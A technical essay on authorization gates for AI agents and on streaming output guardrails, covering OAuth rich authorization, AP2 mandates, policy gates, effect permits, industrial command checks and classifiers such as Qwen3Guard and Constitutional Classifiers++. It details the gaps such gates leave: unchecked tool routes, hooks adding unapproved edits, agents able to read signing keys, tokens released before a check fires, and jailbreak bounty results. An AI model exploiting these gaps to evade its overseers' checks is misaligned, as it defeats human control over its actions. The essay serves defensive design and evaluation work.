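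A replay also cannot show what an agent would do after a refusal, so Wang ran the token program live six more times, three for delegation and three for temporal failures. It blocked the unapproved calls in all six runs, but none of the sessions completed its task. In the delegation runs, the instructions forbade the main agent from running the script itself. In the temporal runs, the agent could still have opened the file with a reading tool that the program did not check. A gate that rejects every session but the first prevents unwanted reuse of a rule in later sessions, but it also makes "always allow" expire when the first session ends. The study did not test whether the token could permit legitimate reuse of a rule while refusing unwanted reuse.

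Live runs also confirmed the gap in coverage. In one, the program denied five commands the agent issued to inspect the repository before and after the commit. It correctly accepted the approved commit, which again included the edit to the notes.

### How much the study can show

All the rates come from one version of Claude Code with one model. Wang also tried to test OpenAI's Codex but could not find a separate approval for each call in the mode that runs without a user. Codex may check calls in its interactive mode, so this is weak evidence about the product as a whole.

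The environments were built so that a failure could occur. For example, every repository in the argument test had a hook that staged everything, so the 45% rate describes what the agent did when such a hook was present, not how often commits include unwanted edits in ordinary projects. In the temporal test, Wang simulated the earlier session rather than running one, by saving a rule beforehand and, for the token, attaching an invented session identifier.

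No one approved anything during the runs, and all permissions came from settings files. The study therefore measures how a harness applies advance approvals and provides little evidence about approvals given one at a time. The token's handling of one-time approvals is unfinished. Wang also reports that the agent could read the file containing the token's secret key under some conditions.

The runs were not fully independent, because Wang's computer inserted a summary of a previous session into all 138 of them. The confidence intervals assume independence, so they are probably too narrow. The first version of the scoring counted a run as safe if Claude Code had denied any call in it, even when another call had already touched the marker. Correcting this raised the scope result from 16 to 20 failures out of 20.

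These limits affect the percentages more than the mechanism, since one run is enough to show that a hook can add an edit to an approved commit. For the percentages to help someone choose between products, the study would need other harnesses, ordinary repositories and a policy based on what users expect. It would be particularly useful to ask people who click "always allow" whether they mean this session, this project or all their work.

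### Narrower approvals in advance

Two standards could help users approve future actions more precisely. The first extends OAuth, which many applications use to request access to a user's account on another service. OAuth traditionally describes this access with a scope, a short label such as "payments". If a bank grants Ana's agent this scope, the bank has to decide separately which payments it covers.

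RFC 9396, *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (2023), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, lets the application send structured details instead. Each set of details has a type, and the service that defines the type decides which further fields it contains. A bank might define one for payments like this:

```
{ "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "500.00" },
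  "creditorName": "Marsh Joinery",
  "creditorAccount": "40718823" }
```

The authorization server, the system that requests the user's consent, can show Ana these details on its own page. If she agrees, the server issues an access token tied to them, and the bank checks each payment request against what the token allows. The server must reject unknown types and details that do not fit their type, so an application cannot add an invented field and have it ignored.

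The designer of each type decides what it means, so the format can express either an exact payment or a loose permission. A type that specifies an action but no amount would be little better than the old label. The standard also doesn't make approvals single-use, so the bank needs its own rule against paying twice on one approval.

The second standard, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, concerns purchases by AI agents. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the buyer has authorized, and it distinguishes purchases made with the buyer present from those made in the buyer's absence.

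If the buyer is present, the merchant signs a cart with the exact items and price, and the buyer then signs it too. The result is a Cart Mandate, an approval bound to that cart only.

If the buyer is absent at the time of purchase, no cart exists yet when they sign. Suppose Ana wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for at most 150 euros. She signs an Intent Mandate with her conditions, and the agent can complete the purchase when a cart meets them. A separate Payment Mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present, so they can treat purchases made in the buyer's absence as riskier.

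An Intent Mandate is still a standing permission. The signature proves which conditions Ana accepted, which helps in a later dispute, but not that a particular cart meets them. A gate can compare a price with a limit of 150 euros, but if Ana also asked for "good seats", a person or a program has to interpret the phrase, and her signature is valid even if the interpretation is poor.

The forms of approval differ in how much they leave for later:

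| Approval | Fixed when the user approves | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| "Allow Always" for Marketplace replies | the account and the kind of action | the buyer, the price and what each reply discloses |
| `npm run test *` | the start of the command | other arguments and everything the script does |
| Rich authorization for one payment | the amount, payee and account | repeated use, unless the bank forbids it |
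| Intent Mandate | conditions such as a price limit | the exact cart and the reading of vague conditions |
| Cart Mandate | the exact items and price | nothing in the order itself |

### Fewer prompts or closer coverage

Robb's sale shows that a user does not always have to choose between approving every action in advance and approving each one separately. If ten buyers had sent him forty messages about the keyboard, approving each reply would have meant forty prompts, most of them for answers such as "yes, it's still available". With "Allow Always", he saw one prompt and lost control of the sale. If he had allowed the assistant to answer questions but still required approval for each deal, including the release of his address, he might have seen only one or two more prompts.

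Such a permission is harder to enforce for messages than for payments, because a payment request has a field for the amount, while an acceptance on Marketplace is just a sentence. The agent could have separate tools for answering a question, accepting an offer and sharing the pickup address, so that the gate can apply a different rule to each. The question-answering tool could then run without access to the address. If the agent has only one tool for sending text, the gate needs a classifier to recognise an acceptance, and the classifier will sometimes be wrong. Since a missed acceptance brings someone to Robb's door and a needless prompt takes him only a few seconds, the gate should ask him when the classification is in doubt.

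After the incident, Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, and Muse said it would, according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. Requiring his approval at that point is sensible, but given the test with his friends, he would be safer if the gate enforced the rule.

Standing permissions also need to stay visible after users grant them, because users cannot narrow or withdraw a permission they do not know about. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!*, a Reuters report, describes a Meta employee who was surprised when Muse mentioned a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. A colleague found that Muse had permission to read notifications on Android phones by default. Meta replied that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Whichever account is right, the employee did not remember granting the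 permission.

Withdrawing a permission does not undo what an agent has already done with it. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press that there is "no taking back" data an agent has seen. This is a good reason to treat reversible and irreversible actions differently. A developer can give an agent standing permission to run tests in an isolated copy of a project and discard the copy if something goes wrong. Robb largely disconnected Muse from his apps, but the buyer still had his address.

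## Where the gate sits and how it refuses

Suppose a gate compares every call to Ana's `send_payment` tool with a payment she has approved. If her agent can also run shell commands, and her bank login is in a file on the same computer, the agent can pay someone without calling `send_payment`, and the gate's comparison, though exact, never runs. Binding therefore depends on complete mediation, which means that either the agent has no other route to the effect or the gate sits at a point that every route passes through.

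### Four places for a gate

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, points out that the user who requested a task, the model that chooses an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. Each has different information, so where a gate sits determines what it can compare.

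| Position | What a check there can observe | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | the conversation and the stated reason for the action | nothing forces the model to comply |
| The agent's software | the tool, its arguments and the session | what a script does once it has started |
| The service that applies the effect | the request as it arrives and the current state of its own records | the user's instruction, unless the request carries it, and effects on other services |
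| The operating system | files, programs and network connections, whichever tool opened them | what a permitted connection is for |

A rule in the model's instructions is not really a gate, because no separate component can block the action. Robb's instruction to Muse about his address was such a rule.

A gate in the agent's software cannot monitor what another program does once the application hands control to it. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) illustrates this limit with guidance from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The Git hook that added an unapproved edit to a commit ran after such a handoff, so the gate could not monitor it.

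The operating system can restrict that other program, but it has little information about what the program's actions mean. In Uchibeke's example, both a policy check and a sandbox (an isolated environment with restricted access) can stop an agent from reading a system's password file. But if the agent charges $500 when its limit is $100, the sandbox lets the charge through because the agent is allowed to contact the payment service. Uchibeke concludes that agents handling money, data or code need both policy checks and sandboxes.

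Some designs combine isolation with access control. ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, checks network requests instead of clicks because, as Rashidi explains, any change to a website's data must eventually reach its server as a request. ceLLMate also needs a map from raw requests to meaningful actions, which someone has to write and maintain. Rashidi found almost no studies that compare isolation with access control on the same benchmark, so the case for putting the gate in any given position rests mostly on reasoning about what it can observe there.

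### One request before a tool call

Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport is a gate in the agent's software. Its decision has three inputs: the tool call, a policy for that kind of action, and a "passport", a signed record of the agent's permitted actions and limits. Take the $500 charge again:

1. The harness pauses the call and sends it to the policy program.
2. The program confirms that the passport is active and includes payments. It then finds the payment policy and checks that the agent's identity has been verified to the level the policy requires.
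3. It evaluates the policy's rules. The rule `amount > limits.max_per_tx` is true, because 500 is more than 100.
4. It returns a denial with the code `oap.limit_exceeded` and signs a record of the agent, tool, arguments, decision and time.
5. The harness doesn't run the charge, and it can tell the user why.

The decision doesn't use a language model, so the same inputs always give the same result. The specification also includes a third possible decision, to ask a person, but the reference implementation doesn't support it yet.

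If the gate allows the call, the design relies on the harness to run exactly that call. The algorithm does not require the payment service to verify the signed decision, so a compromised harness could change the amount after approval or skip the gate.

The 74.6% and 0% success rates mentioned earlier come from a public contest run by Uchibeke's company, in which people try to talk a banking agent into unauthorized transfers. The contest has five levels with different policies. These are the easiest and the hardest:

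| | Permissive policy | Restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |
| Policy decisions | 586 | 1,911 |
| Share of decisions that were denials | 1% | 100% |

At the permissive level, the model refused to request a transfer in about a quarter of attempts, and the gate allowed nearly all the rest. The contest is good evidence that persuading a model is easier than changing a fixed rule.

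The 0% is less impressive than it looks. Uchibeke describes the restrictive policy as having no capabilities and a limit of zero dollars, and a gate that refuses every transfer will always score 0%. Elsewhere, Uchibeke writes that the policy permitted transfers to listed recipients within set limits. Even if it did, the contest had no honest customers, so it couldn't measure how much legitimate work the gate would block. Contestants also chose their own levels, and Uchibeke, who founded the company that sells the product, calls the comparison observational.

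The gate took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, and 99% of decisions took less than 77 milliseconds. These figures exclude network time to and from the company's server. Running the check locally took longer, a median of 174 milliseconds, because each check started a new Python process. Uchibeke considers this acceptable because tool calls typically take 200 milliseconds to several seconds.

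Version 1.0 evaluates each call independently, so an agent with a limit of $100 per payment could make fifty payments of $90, and the gate would approve each one. A draft of the next version adds running totals. Surapani and colleagues name run-time enforcement and limits on accumulated actions as the two main unsolved problems in the field.

### A permit that the effect uses up

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that obtain new resources, such as a rented server or an account. An agent may have permission to rent a server and pay the right price, yet receive one with administrator rights that nobody meant to grant. In the paper's design, a broker (a program between the agent and the provider) quarantines each new resource until it has inspected what the resource can do. The agent then receives only a reference to the resource,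 and each protected use of the resource requires a single-use effect permit.

The permit names the complete effect, including who acts, on what target, for which recipient and for what purpose. It also records the current versions of the policy and the resource, an expiry time and a key for the operation. Holding a permit does nothing by itself. When the effect is due, the broker does the following:

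```
begin transaction
    read the current resource, policy and time
    if permit matches them, has not expired and is unused:
        mark permit as used
        apply effect
        store receipt
    else:
        refuse
end transaction
```

A transaction either completes all its changes or makes none. If these steps were separate, the broker could crash between them. If it had marked the permit as used but not yet paid, the payment would never happen, because a retry would fail. If it had paid but not yet marked the permit, a retry would pay twice. Separate steps would also reopen the gap between check and use.

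Many effects, such as a bank transfer, happen outside the broker's database. For these, Zhu and Wang require the receiving service to redeem the permit itself as part of accepting the request. They explicitly rule out checking the permit in one process and then calling a program that does not handle it. By that standard, the Open Agent Passport's check before the tool call is not enough.

Zhu and Wang tested the permit by stopping the broker at five points around the commit and by replaying used permits 32 times. No effect occurred twice, but the effects were only entries in a local record. A more realistic test started programs in Docker, a system for running software in isolated containers. Both legitimate attempts succeeded, and sixteen unsafe ones caused no unauthorized start. But Docker keeps its own records, so the broker had to use up the permit just before it sent the start command.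 A crash between those two steps would leave a used permit and no running container. As they acknowledge, their most realistic test therefore lacked the shared transaction that the design calls for.

### Restarting a conveyor belt

Programmable logic controllers in factories run in repeated cycles called scans. In each scan, the controller reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs, so it can check and act in one step. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test where the last check should run.

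In one example, a planner based on a language model decides to restart a conveyor, but an operator pauses the line to clear a jam while the command is on its way. To catch outdated commands like this, each command carries the time of the decision, a maximum age and a list of preconditions, such as "the line is in run mode". A program called XAIR rechecks these just before the command is released. But XAIR reads a copy of the line's state, and the controller, which holds the original, may have changed the state since the copy was made.

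D'Agati and colleagues paused an emulated line shortly after each command. In a second set of trials, they paused the line and then resumed it. The table gives the results when XAIR rechecked each command before release:

| Last check | Ran while the line was paused | Ran after a pause had ended |
|---|---|---|
| XAIR checks its copy | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Controller checks the current state | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
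| Controller compares the state's version | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

A controller that checks only the current state cannot detect a pause that has already ended. The version number advances with every change, so the third arrangement also rejects commands issued before the pause. The factory can decide whether it should, since some interruptions are harmless.

The zeros for paused lines follow from the design, as D'Agati and colleagues say. The 567 is the informative result, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in factories, because the experimenters deliberately placed the pauses close to the commands. On their main test system, XAIR's check missed at least half of the pauses that came 6 to 16 milliseconds after a command. In a real production log, fewer than 1% of decisions became outdated within a minute if they were spread over a machine's idle time, compared with 14% if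 they were made the moment a machine became idle. All the controllers were software, and no physical conveyor moved.

### Keeping the keys from the agent

A gate accepts anything with a valid signature, so an agent that can sign approvals can approve its own actions. The Approval Token uses one secret key both to create and to verify approvals, so a gate that can check a token can also forge one. Signatures like the one from Ana's phone avoid this because the gate holds only the public key.

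The agent also shouldn't hold the credentials that produce the effect. If Ana's agent has her bank password, it can act without approval. Zhu and Wang let only their broker hold such credentials, and they exclude any provider whose interface makes this impossible.

Write access to the policy is as powerful as a signing key. D'Agati and colleagues let only the holder of an operator's token change XAIR's policy. But their prototype doesn't authenticate the programs that report the line's state, so a program that falsely reported "running" could get a restart approved. The team treats authentication as a requirement for any real deployment.

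### When evidence is missing

A gate that fails closed refuses any action it cannot confirm is allowed. The Open Agent Passport does this when the policy service is unreachable, the passport has expired or a required field is absent. Operators can configure it to fail open while they develop or migrate a system, and the log records that choice.

A gate should not refuse by default when a command makes things safer. If XAIR loses its connection to the stored state, it blocks a command to restart the conveyor but still lets an ordinary stop command through. The operator's policy determines which commands count as stops, so a planner cannot get a restart through by labelling it a stop. Emergency stops bypass XAIR.

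A stop also cancels earlier commands to the same machine. XAIR released 238 of 330 restart commands after a stop in trials without this rule, and none in trials with it.

### Retries and records

Failing closed does not settle what to do when the gate has sent a request and received no answer. If the bank doesn't reply to Ana's payment, the money may or may not have moved. Treating silence as failure and sending a new payment could pay the joiner twice. Zhu and Wang give each operation a key that stays the same across retries, and they specify a recovery for each point at which the process might stop:

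| Process stopped | Recovery |
|---|---|
| before sending the request | send it under the same key |
| after the provider acted, before its answer arrived | ask the provider about that key |
| after preparing the permit, before the effect | check everything again |
| after the effect, before returning the receipt | return the stored receipt |

XAIR similarly returns the existing record when a planner resubmits a command, but only while XAIR keeps the command's identifier. After that, the same command could run again.

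An audit record must show what happened to a command after it was approved, as well as the approval itself. XAIR has separate states for authorized, released, withheld and confirmed commands, and for commands whose effect is unknown. Without these states, an investigator couldn't tell whether an authorized restart had reached the conveyor or been stopped at the last check. But XAIR's log of committed commands omits stops, so it isn't a complete record of the commands the machine received.

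The Open Agent Passport's signed records show what the gate decided, but not whether the bank then paid. The system writes each log entry after returning its decision, which takes about nine milliseconds, so a crash in that interval could presumably leave an executed call without an entry. Zhu and Wang avoid this by storing a receipt in the same transaction as the effect. The receipt names the permit, so an investigator can trace the effect to the decision that allowed it.

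### Delay, needless refusals and omitted facts

Delay is usually the smallest of these drawbacks. XAIR took about six milliseconds to validate a command on a small embedded computer, which is negligible when a language model takes a second to decide. That would be too slow for fast reactions such as collision avoidance, which D'Agati and colleagues leave to the controllers.

Needless refusals are a bigger problem. As with the support tickets, a gate that compares one version number for everything also rejects commands after unrelated changes. For random updates at a rate λ, with a time Δ between validation and the final check, the probability that a valid command fails is:

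```
P(refused) = 1 − e^(−λΔ)
```

With 20 updates a second and a gap of 5 milliseconds, λΔ is 0.1, so the gate refuses about 10% of valid commands. On the main test system, a gate that checked a version number for the entire factory state refused 12% of valid commands at 20 updates a second and 64% at 100. When the version number covered only the values each command depended on, the gate refused none.

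Even when narrowed to those values, the version still blocked 37% of valid commands when a command required pressure below a threshold and the pressure fluctuated without reaching it. Tracking only whether the condition had stopped being true reduced this to zero, but it creates more work for the system that stores the state. With 10,000 registered conditions, that system could apply only about five to eleven updates a second.

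A narrow version makes it more important to list the right facts. When D'Agati and colleagues left the line's state out of a command's preconditions, XAIR released the command after every pause. Operators can prevent this by adding conditions that a planner cannot remove, but they have to know which ones matter. When Zhu and Wang's broker can't determine a listed property, it uses the worst-case value or refuses to activate the resource, but like XAIR, it can't fail closed on a fact that nobody listed.

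## Checking text while a model is writing it

A check on a payment can compare the complete request with an approval. But readers usually start reading a model's answer before the model has finished writing it, when there is no complete answer to check. Any verdict reached during that time applies only to the text that existed when the check began.

### Which text a check covers

Suppose a pharmacy's website has an assistant that is allowed to explain what medicines are for but must leave children's doses to the pharmacist. A customer asks what a cough syrup contains. A check on the prompt correctly passes this question, but the model may include a child's dose in its answer, which only a check on the answer can catch.

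A check on a draft doesn't cover later changes, just as a review of a pull request doesn't cover commits added afterward. Suppose a draft for adults says "no more than four doses in 24 hours" and passes. The website then has the model condense the draft into a table, which turns the limit into an instruction: "4 doses / 24 h". If the customer clicks "regenerate", the model writes a new answer that nobody has checked. The website can prevent both problems by sending only text whose digest matches that of the approved text.

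Approving one turn doesn't approve the next either. After the answer about ingredients, the customer may ask "and for a six-year-old?", and the reply may contain the dose. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open guardrail models from Alibaba's Qwen team. One version reads the conversation for context but is instructed to judge only the last query or answer, so the website has to run it again on every turn.

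Systems with several agents have further gaps. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns developers not to rely on these guardrails alone if they need a check around every tool call. If the pharmacy's assistant passes the question to a second agent, neither guardrail checks the message between them.

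### Blocking and parallel guardrails

A blocking guardrail finishes before the model starts, while a parallel guardrail runs at the same time as the model so the user doesn't have to wait for the check. In the SDK's JavaScript version, input guardrails run in parallel unless the developer sets `runInParallel` to false, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails* documentation.

Suppose a check on the prompt takes 0.9 seconds, and the model needs 0.6 seconds to decide to cancel a customer's order:

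| Time | Parallel guardrail | Blocking guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | check and model both start | check starts |
| 0.6 s | model calls the cancellation tool | check still running |
| 0.9 s | check fails and the run stops | check fails and the model never starts |
| Result | the order may already be cancelled | the order is unchanged |

When a parallel check fails, the SDK raises an error and halts the run. By then, OpenAI notes, the model may have consumed tokens (the words and word pieces it reads and writes) or run tools. If the application streams the answer, the customer may also have read part of it. The wasted tokens cost a little money, but stopping the run does not restore a cancelled order or recall a sent email.

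OpenAI recommends a blocking check when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high, and a parallel check when speed matters more than avoiding "speculative work". That phrase suits a model that only writes text, but an agent with tools may do something with a lasting effect before the check finishes. A developer could let the agent start immediately but make every tool call with a lasting effect wait for the verdict on the prompt. The user would then wait only if the agent made such a call before the check had finished.

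Output guardrails involve a similar choice. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, which documents a separate guardrails library, describes two modes. In the default mode, the user sees nothing until every check has finished. In the streaming mode, the user sees text immediately while the output checks run, so violating content may appear briefly.

### How much text gets out

Developers stream answers because people dislike waiting. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a test of 20 requests in which the first token arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. The slowest response without streaming took 7.4 seconds.

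If a guardrail checks the answer at intervals while the text keeps flowing, the most that can reach the reader between the start of a harmful passage and the moment the check stops it is:

```
exposure = tokens between checks + output speed × check delay
```

Suppose a model writes 60 tokens a second, and a check runs every 100 tokens and takes half a second. In the worst case, a harmful passage starts with the first token after a check. The model then writes 100 tokens before the next check begins, and another 60 × 0.5 = 30 while it runs. Up to 130 tokens of the passage reach the reader, or roughly a hundred English words, which is easily enough to include a dose or a password.

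The website could instead hold each batch until its check finishes. The reader would then see none of the harmful batch but would wait longer for the first words. The wait for the first batch, measured from when the model starts writing, is the exposure divided by the output speed, because holding text back for that long prevents the exposure.

| Tokens between checks | Check delay | Most tokens released if text flows freely | Wait for the first text if held |
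|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 s | 130 | 2.2 s |
| 100 | 0.1 s | 106 | 1.8 s |
| 25 | 0.5 s | 55 | 0.9 s |
| 25 | 0.1 s | 31 | 0.5 s |

With the original settings, holding text back delays the start of the output by 2.2 seconds but the end by only half a second, because the checks run while the model keeps writing. The delay at the end stays this short only if the checks keep up with the model. In the third row, a new batch is ready every 0.42 seconds but each check takes 0.5 seconds, so the system has to run two checks at once or fall steadily behind.

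Checking more often also takes more compute if each check rereads the answer so far. For a 1,000-token answer, checking every 100 tokens means reading 5,500 tokens in total, and checking every 25 means reading 20,500.

The formula assumes that the first check to include the harmful passage detects it. If that check misses it and the next one succeeds, the exposure in the example rises to 230 tokens. The formula also counts every token after the passage begins, harmful or not. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) uses a narrower measure for video, counting only the harmful frames a viewer has already seen. It also measures the probability of interrupting a harmless stream, because a guardrail that stopped every stream would have no exposure.

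### Holding text back and taking it back

By default, some products check text before sending it and others check it afterward. Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models, buffers and checks text before sending it unless the developer chooses otherwise, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit sends new tokens to the reader before checking them, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming*. A failed check ends the stream, but the reader still has everything sent so far. Setting `stream_first` to false makes the toolkit check the text before sending it.

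Checking an answer in batches can also miss a forbidden phrase that begins in one batch and ends in the next. NVIDIA's toolkit therefore includes the last tokens of each batch in the next check. This works for phrases shorter than the overlap.

For patterns of any length, the program has to remember its progress instead. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, describes such a filter, built for a commercial assistant by the company where Frost works. Each rule has two patterns, and the filter blocks the answer when both have appeared. In one demonstration, the patterns are the whole words "color" and "shape":

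| New chunk | "color" found? | "shape" found? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| `color` | for now | no | release |
| `s ` | no, the word was "colors" | no | release |
| `color ` | yes | no | release |
| `shape` | yes | for now | withhold |

The filter checks each chunk before releasing it, so it withholds the one that completes the forbidden combination. But the reader already has the earlier chunks, and the filter may have blocked the last one too soon, since the next letter could have turned "shape" into "shapes".

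Frost proves that, at every chunk, the filter makes the same decision as a program that rescans all the text so far. The production code matched rescanning in all 101,653 test cases. With chunks of 64 characters, the filter processed 16,384 characters in 30 milliseconds, while rescanning took 97. Rescanning was faster with chunks of 512. The guarantee is exact because the rules concern spelling. It doesn't cover the same harmful idea expressed in other words, and Frost doesn't claim evidence of safety in that wider sense.

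Retraction deals with text that has already been sent. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) describes a translation program that combines it with a short delay. The program holds back the first 64 characters and checks them for fragments of its own instructions and for too much untranslated text. It then streams the translation and repeats the full check at the end. If the translation fails, the program removes it from the screen and replaces it. Retraction works well for a bad translation because the reader mainly needs the right text in the end. It does little about a leaked password, which the reader may already have copied, and it can't undo what another program has already done in response to the streamed text.

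### Classifiers that follow every token

The exposure formula suggests checking after every token, with a check fast enough to add almost no delay. Classifiers trained on finished answers are poorly suited to this because they treat half an answer as if it were complete. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) points out this problem and introduces 29,000 examples, with a label on each token, for training better classifiers.

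The streaming version of Qwen3Guard is a second language model, with small classification layers added, that reads the answer as the main model writes it. For each new token, it rates the text as safe, controversial or unsafe, without rereading what came before. It flags an answer only after two problematic tokens in a row, so that a single odd token doesn't stop a harmless answer.

To train it, Zhao and colleagues needed to know where each harmful answer turned harmful. They cut each answer off after every token, had several models continue it, and marked the cut-off point if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. A harmless opening can also lead to many harmful continuations, so another model judged whether the text up to that point was itself unsafe. They applied the label only when both tests agreed.

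The streaming version of the classifier scored about two points lower on the benchmarks than the version that reads complete answers. In a test on 813 unsafe answers in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence, its first flag fell within that sentence almost 86% of the time. Detection was harder when the text included the model's reasoning before its answer, and the classifier caught about 67% of those cases within the first 128 tokens.

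*Predict, Don't React* (2026) deliberately allows a check to flag text that is not yet unsafe. Its classifier, StreamGuard, estimates how harmful the likely continuations are, so it can stop an answer before the harm appears. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 81.9 on streamed answers, against 80.4 for the largest streaming Qwen3Guard. Such a forecast can prevent any exposure to harmful text, but it concerns text that the model might write, and if the gate stops the answer, nobody learns whether it would have turned out harmful.

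A streaming classifier has many chances to raise a false alarm. In the usual scoring, as *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes it, one alarm anywhere makes the whole answer count as unsafe. If each token had an independent chance *p* of a false alarm, a harmless answer of *T* tokens would be interrupted with probability:

```
P(interrupted) = 1 − (1 − p)^T
```

If a check wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless tokens, and its errors are independent, a harmless 500-token response has an almost 5% chance of being flagged at least once. Real errors cluster, so this figure is only illustrative. Designers reduce the risk of false alarms by requiring two flags in a row or averaging the scores over several tokens.

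*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) argues that a classifier may look effective on a benchmark because it reacts to a harmful question, without having detected anything in the answer. The report's benchmark therefore includes answers that begin with a long harmless passage, and the classifier must not flag them until the harm starts. The report also questions the reliability of labels on single tokens, since harm often depends on the surrounding words.

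A comparison by Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, shows what accuracy costs. They ran three streaming checkers on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. One was the smallest streaming Qwen3Guard, a separate model. SingProbe is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal values, called hidden states. Their own design, ToRA, runs a lightly modified copy of the main model's upper layers in the same step as the original. They set each checker's threshold to flag at most 5%, and then at most 1%, of a set of safe answers:

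| | Qwen3Guard (streaming) | SingProbe | ToRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers detected, 5% false alarms allowed | 84.7% | 71.8% | 83.6% |
| Unsafe answers detected, 1% allowed | 61.0% | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| Median delay after the harm begins, 5% allowed | 7 tokens | 7 tokens | 5 tokens |
| Median delay, 1% allowed | 17 tokens | 12 tokens | 8.3 tokens |
| Added time per token | 85.9% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
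| Added memory | about 2,050 MiB | about 6 MiB | about 9 MiB |

The delays show that readers can see more than one token of a harmful passage even when the classifier checks every token, because it needs to read some of the passage before it can recognise the harm. The medians don't cover answers that a checker missed, which readers received in full.

Interrupting one harmless answer in twenty would annoy users, so the 1% row is closer to practical use. In that row, even the best checker missed 39% of unsafe answers. Qwen3Guard's overhead looks unusually high because it was as large as the model it guarded. The same classifier would add proportionally far less overhead to a much larger model. ToRA's results are impressive for its overhead, but its training used Qwen3Guard to locate where harm began, so it may miss some of the same harmful content.

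Checking less often also saves computation. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that runs as a side path of the model it guards and can score a sample of tokens instead of every one. Some versions still update their memory at every token, so each score reflects all the earlier text. Skipping scores should delay detection, but the paper's analysis of early detection doesn't measure this because it used the scores for every token.

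When a streaming check fails, the software can also try again. CARE, a framework that Zhao and colleagues combined with Qwen3Guard, holds a buffer of 40 tokens. If the classifier flags something, CARE rolls the answer back, steers the model towards a safer version and checks the new text, with up to five retries. Without a reasoning phase, the share of answers that one judge model considered safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. Users waited an average of 70 extra tokens, or just over a second at 60 tokens a second.

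### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on written rules about permitted and forbidden content, chiefly to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 ordinary conversations.

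Checking the prompt and the answer separately can miss an answer that looks harmless alone but is harmful as a reply to a particular question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two separate checks with an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then judges the answer in batches, together with the prompt, while the model writes.

This covered more but cost half as much again, so they added a cheap first stage. In the final system, a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal values, scores the exchange as the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, a second classifier examines the exchange, and the decision combines both scores:

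```
final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score
```

The probe requires very little extra computation because it uses values the model has already computed. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with eight billion for a small separate classifier.

The probe's training data labelled whole exchanges, but many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, so an ordinary training method would train the probe to score those openings as harmful. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so it could still give a harmless opening a low score. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training and use a running average in deployment, so one extreme score does not stop an answer.

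They paid people to search for weaknesses in four successive systems. A high-risk vulnerability is a method that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| System | Cost, with the earlier design as 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
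| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in compute is the clearest result. The last three systems are hard to rank by robustness, because one more discovery in the final row would have doubled its discovery rate. The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 version's 0.38%, but its own rebuild of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

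The final figures come from a month in which the system scored real traffic in the background. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged about one in 110 of those exchanges, or about 0.05% of all traffic. That is an upper limit on false refusals, since some flagged requests were presumably harmful. It is far below the 1% allowed in the comparison by Zibakhsh and colleagues, but Anthropic's classifiers target a narrow range of content that ordinary conversations rarely come close to.

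In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded attempts, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attempt as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point in the answer. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attempts succeeded. When an answer is streamed, a flag near the end comes after the reader has received most of the text, so the number of tokens released before each flag would be a better measure.

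### How far a model's own refusal reaches

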